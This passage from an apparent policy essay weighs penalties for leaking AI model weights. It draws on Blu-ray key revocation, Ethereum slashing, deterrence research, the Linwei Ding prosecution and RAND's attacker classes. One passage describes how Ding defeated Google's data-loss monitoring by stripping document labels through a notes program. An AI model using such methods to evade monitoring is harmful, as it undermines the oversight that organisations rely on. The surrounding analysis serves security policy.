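### Blu-ray keys and blockchain deposits

Goyal and colleagues point out that traitor tracing is widely used despite its limits. This shows that companies consider it worth having, but it is weaker evidence of deterrence than a fall in piracy would be.

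The best-known example is AACS, the system that encrypts films on Blu-ray discs. Every player has a set of keys, and each disc carries data from which authorised players can compute the key to the film. When the organisation that runs AACS learns that pirates have a player's keys, it can revoke those keys so they don't work on new discs. Studios can also include several versions of short scenes, each readable by only some players, to narrow down which player a pirated copy came from.

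In early 2007, hackers extracted keys from WinDVD, Corel's software player. AACS revoked the keys, and WinDVD owners had to install an update to keep watching new discs. In May, pirates reportedly had a key for the next generation of discs about a week before those discs reached the shops. SlySoft sold a program that removed the encryption, and it kept its player keys secret. Later versions fetched each new film's key from a server, so customers never saw a player key that AACS could revoke. The computer scientist J. Alex Halderman had described this kind of service in January 2007. A court in Antigua fined SlySoft's owner $30,000 in 2014. The company closed in 2016, but its developers soon continued under another name.

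This history supports both sides. The pirates were outside the system, and neither revocation nor a fine stopped them for long. The inconvenience fell on Corel and its customers, although Corel had not leaked anything. A trace might similarly lead to a share holder whose server had been hacked. On the other hand, there is no well-known case of a licensed manufacturer selling its keys, perhaps because manufacturers feared losing their licences or perhaps because they had little to gain.

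Revocation also protects films that haven't come out yet. Once somebody has a model's weights, there is nothing left to revoke.

The blockchain Ethereum punishes misconduct much more reliably. Its validators, who vote on new blocks, each deposit at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks or votes, the two signatures prove the offence. Anyone can submit them, and the network then takes part of the deposit, without a court and regardless of motive. This penalty is called slashing.

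By September 2025, Ethereum had slashed fewer than 500 validators, while more than a million were active. This fits the view that people are deterred when punishment is certain, but most validators also had little to gain from cheating. Most known cases appear to be mistakes, often made by running the same key on two machines. In February 2021, for example, the network slashed 75 validators belonging to the company Staked, which had switched off a safeguard while dealing with a performance problem. Strict liability may therefore punish mainly careless operators.

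Slashing failed to deter when the gain was large. In April 2023, somebody used a validator to take about $25 million from automated traders, which involved signing two conflicting blocks. The network slashed the validator, but its entire deposit was worth less than $60,000. If the cheater keeps the gain, the penalty has to exceed it to deter, even with p = 1. US prosecutors charged two brothers in 2024, and their trial ended without a verdict in November 2025.

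### Certainty and severity

In the formula P > G/p, doubling the probability of punishment, p, has the same effect as doubling the penalty, P. Gary Becker used this kind of calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the paper that introduced economists to the subject. He noted that people who like taking risks respond more to a higher probability of punishment than to an equivalent increase in the penalty.

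Criminologists have found a similar pattern. Daniel Nagin's review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that the severity of punishment does. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters many more people. If this applies to servers, a one in ten chance of losing $1 billion would deter less than the formula predicts, and the developer should try to raise p first.

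Certain but mild punishment doesn't always work either. In a trial in Hawaii, probationers went to jail for a few days whenever they failed or missed a drug test. In the following year, they were 55% less likely than a control group to be arrested for a new crime. A later trial in four other states found no such difference.

Most of this research concerns street crime, drugs and drunk driving. A cloud company with lawyers may weigh the risk of being caught more carefully than a burglar. In 2016, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues reviewed studies of corporate crime and found that combinations of measures had more consistent effects than any single measure. That would favour combining tracing with inspections and deposits.

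### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The recent case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, shows how the steps from leak to punishment can work in practice. While preparing to run a company in China, he copied confidential documents about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models, but he didn't steal model weights.

The Wire China reconstructed the case from court documents and testimony. Ding first uploaded files to a private account in May 2022. He had pasted the text into a notes program, which removed the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for. In early December 2023 Google noticed 66 uploaded files, and an investigator questioned him by video. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator then closed the case. By then Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

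Google discovered the rest because Ding had publicised his company, and a thief who kept quiet would probably have got away. In November he had presented the company to investors in Beijing and boasted of his work at Google, and in late December somebody told Google about the presentation. Investigators then found the uploads in Google's logs within days. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

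Google easily identified Ding once it knew where to look. The arguments in court were about issues such as whether the documents were valuable and whom he meant to help. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026, but in August the judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage. According to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, prosecutors had not shown that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. A tracing scheme wouldn't have helped with that question, since it only identifies whose share leaked.

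The seven remaining counts of trade-secret theft each carry up to ten years in prison. In September the judge sentenced Ding to a year minus one day. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he must also pay over $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, while Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* puts the fine at $2,500. Either way, the total is about 14 or 15 months of the salary a Chinese company had offered him. By comparison, another engineer, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology, according to the US Department of Justice.

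Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and argued that the publicity was enough to discourage others, since he had lost his career and might have to leave the country. The judge said general deterrence was one reason he found it hard to accept a sentence without prison. The lawyers and the judge may both be right about an individual engineer. A company that sells a share doesn't face prison or deportation, although its managers might.

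More than four years passed between the first upload and the sentence. If a seller discounts future losses by 10% a year, a penalty that comes after four years must be 46% larger than an immediate one to deter equally, or $1.46 billion instead of $1 billion.

In October 2026 the State Department also sanctioned five Chinese firms linked to Ding, including his own company and MiraclePlus, which it said had provided seed money. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China objected and promised "necessary measures", and that the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Sanctions can hurt an investor that needs American banks, but they can do little to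 Ding's own company, which his lawyers had already described as defunct.

### Who would steal model weights

RAND's 2024 report listed 38 ways to steal weights and sorted attackers into five classes. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same classes to the theft of research ideas. Each class has a typical maximum budget for one operation. The next table assumes that p is 0.1 and that an attacker spends the whole budget bribing five operators, which is enough to recover the weights in the earlier nine-server example.

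| Class of attacker | Budget for one operation | Bribe per operator | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | $1,000 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Individual professionals | $10,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Leading state-backed groups, ordinary operations | $10 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| The most capable states, top-priority operations | $1 billion | $200 million | $2 billion |

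RAND's budgets describe the scale of an operation rather than the size of a bribe, so the table gives only orders of magnitude. It suggests that realistic penalties could deter operators from taking any bribe the first four classes can offer. For the fifth class, few cloud companies could pay the penalty, and p would also fall well below 0.1 if a state kept the weights to itself.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include legal cover among the resources of the top two classes. The case of the hacker Yin Kecheng shows what such cover can mean. dpa-AFX's *US Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Hackers Who Sold Data From Sensitive Networks* (2025) reports that the FBI began investigating the group APT27, to which US officials link him, in 2014. In 2025 the US announced charges against him for crimes committed between 2013 and 2015 and offered up to $2 million for information leading to his arrest or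 conviction. Homeland Security Newswire's *Treasury Sanctions Company, Hacker Associated with Salt Typhoon* describes him as affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security and links him to a recent break-in at the US Treasury. So he appears to have kept hacking for a decade after the investigation began. He may not have known until 2025 that anyone had identified him. If so, the threat of punishment had little chance to influence him.

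Instead of buying stolen weights, some potential buyers can use distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US security agencies have warned that Chinese AI companies do this to American models. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its model Claude between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). A company that can get much of a model's ability this way should offer less for the weights, which makes the servers easier to deter.

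No court can make a foreign intelligence service pay $1 billion, so tracing fails against the most capable thieves themselves. But a service that buys shares needs sellers, and the operators of rented servers have customers, property and managers that a court can reach. If selling would give an operator's owners a 0.1 probability of losing $500 million, they should refuse any bribe below $50 million. Bribing five operators would then cost $250 million, far more than the budget RAND gives for an ordinary state operation. Even at a probability of 0.01, it would cost $25 million, which is still above that budget. Under an untraceable scheme, each operator might sell for much less.

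If bribes cost more, some states will hack the servers instead. Tracing then identifies operators who are victims and made no choice that the risk of being traced could have changed. Only better security helps against hacking, and strict liability would give operators a reason to pay for it.

A thief can also avoid the servers, because the developer presumably keeps a complete copy of the weights. RAND defines five levels of security, one for each class of attacker. The third is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but not states. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below this level, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, but Reuters could not confirm the report. If it is accurate, a state has little reason to bribe five operators for shares when it could steal the whole model from the developer,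 and a scheme that traces shares would produce no evidence of that theft.
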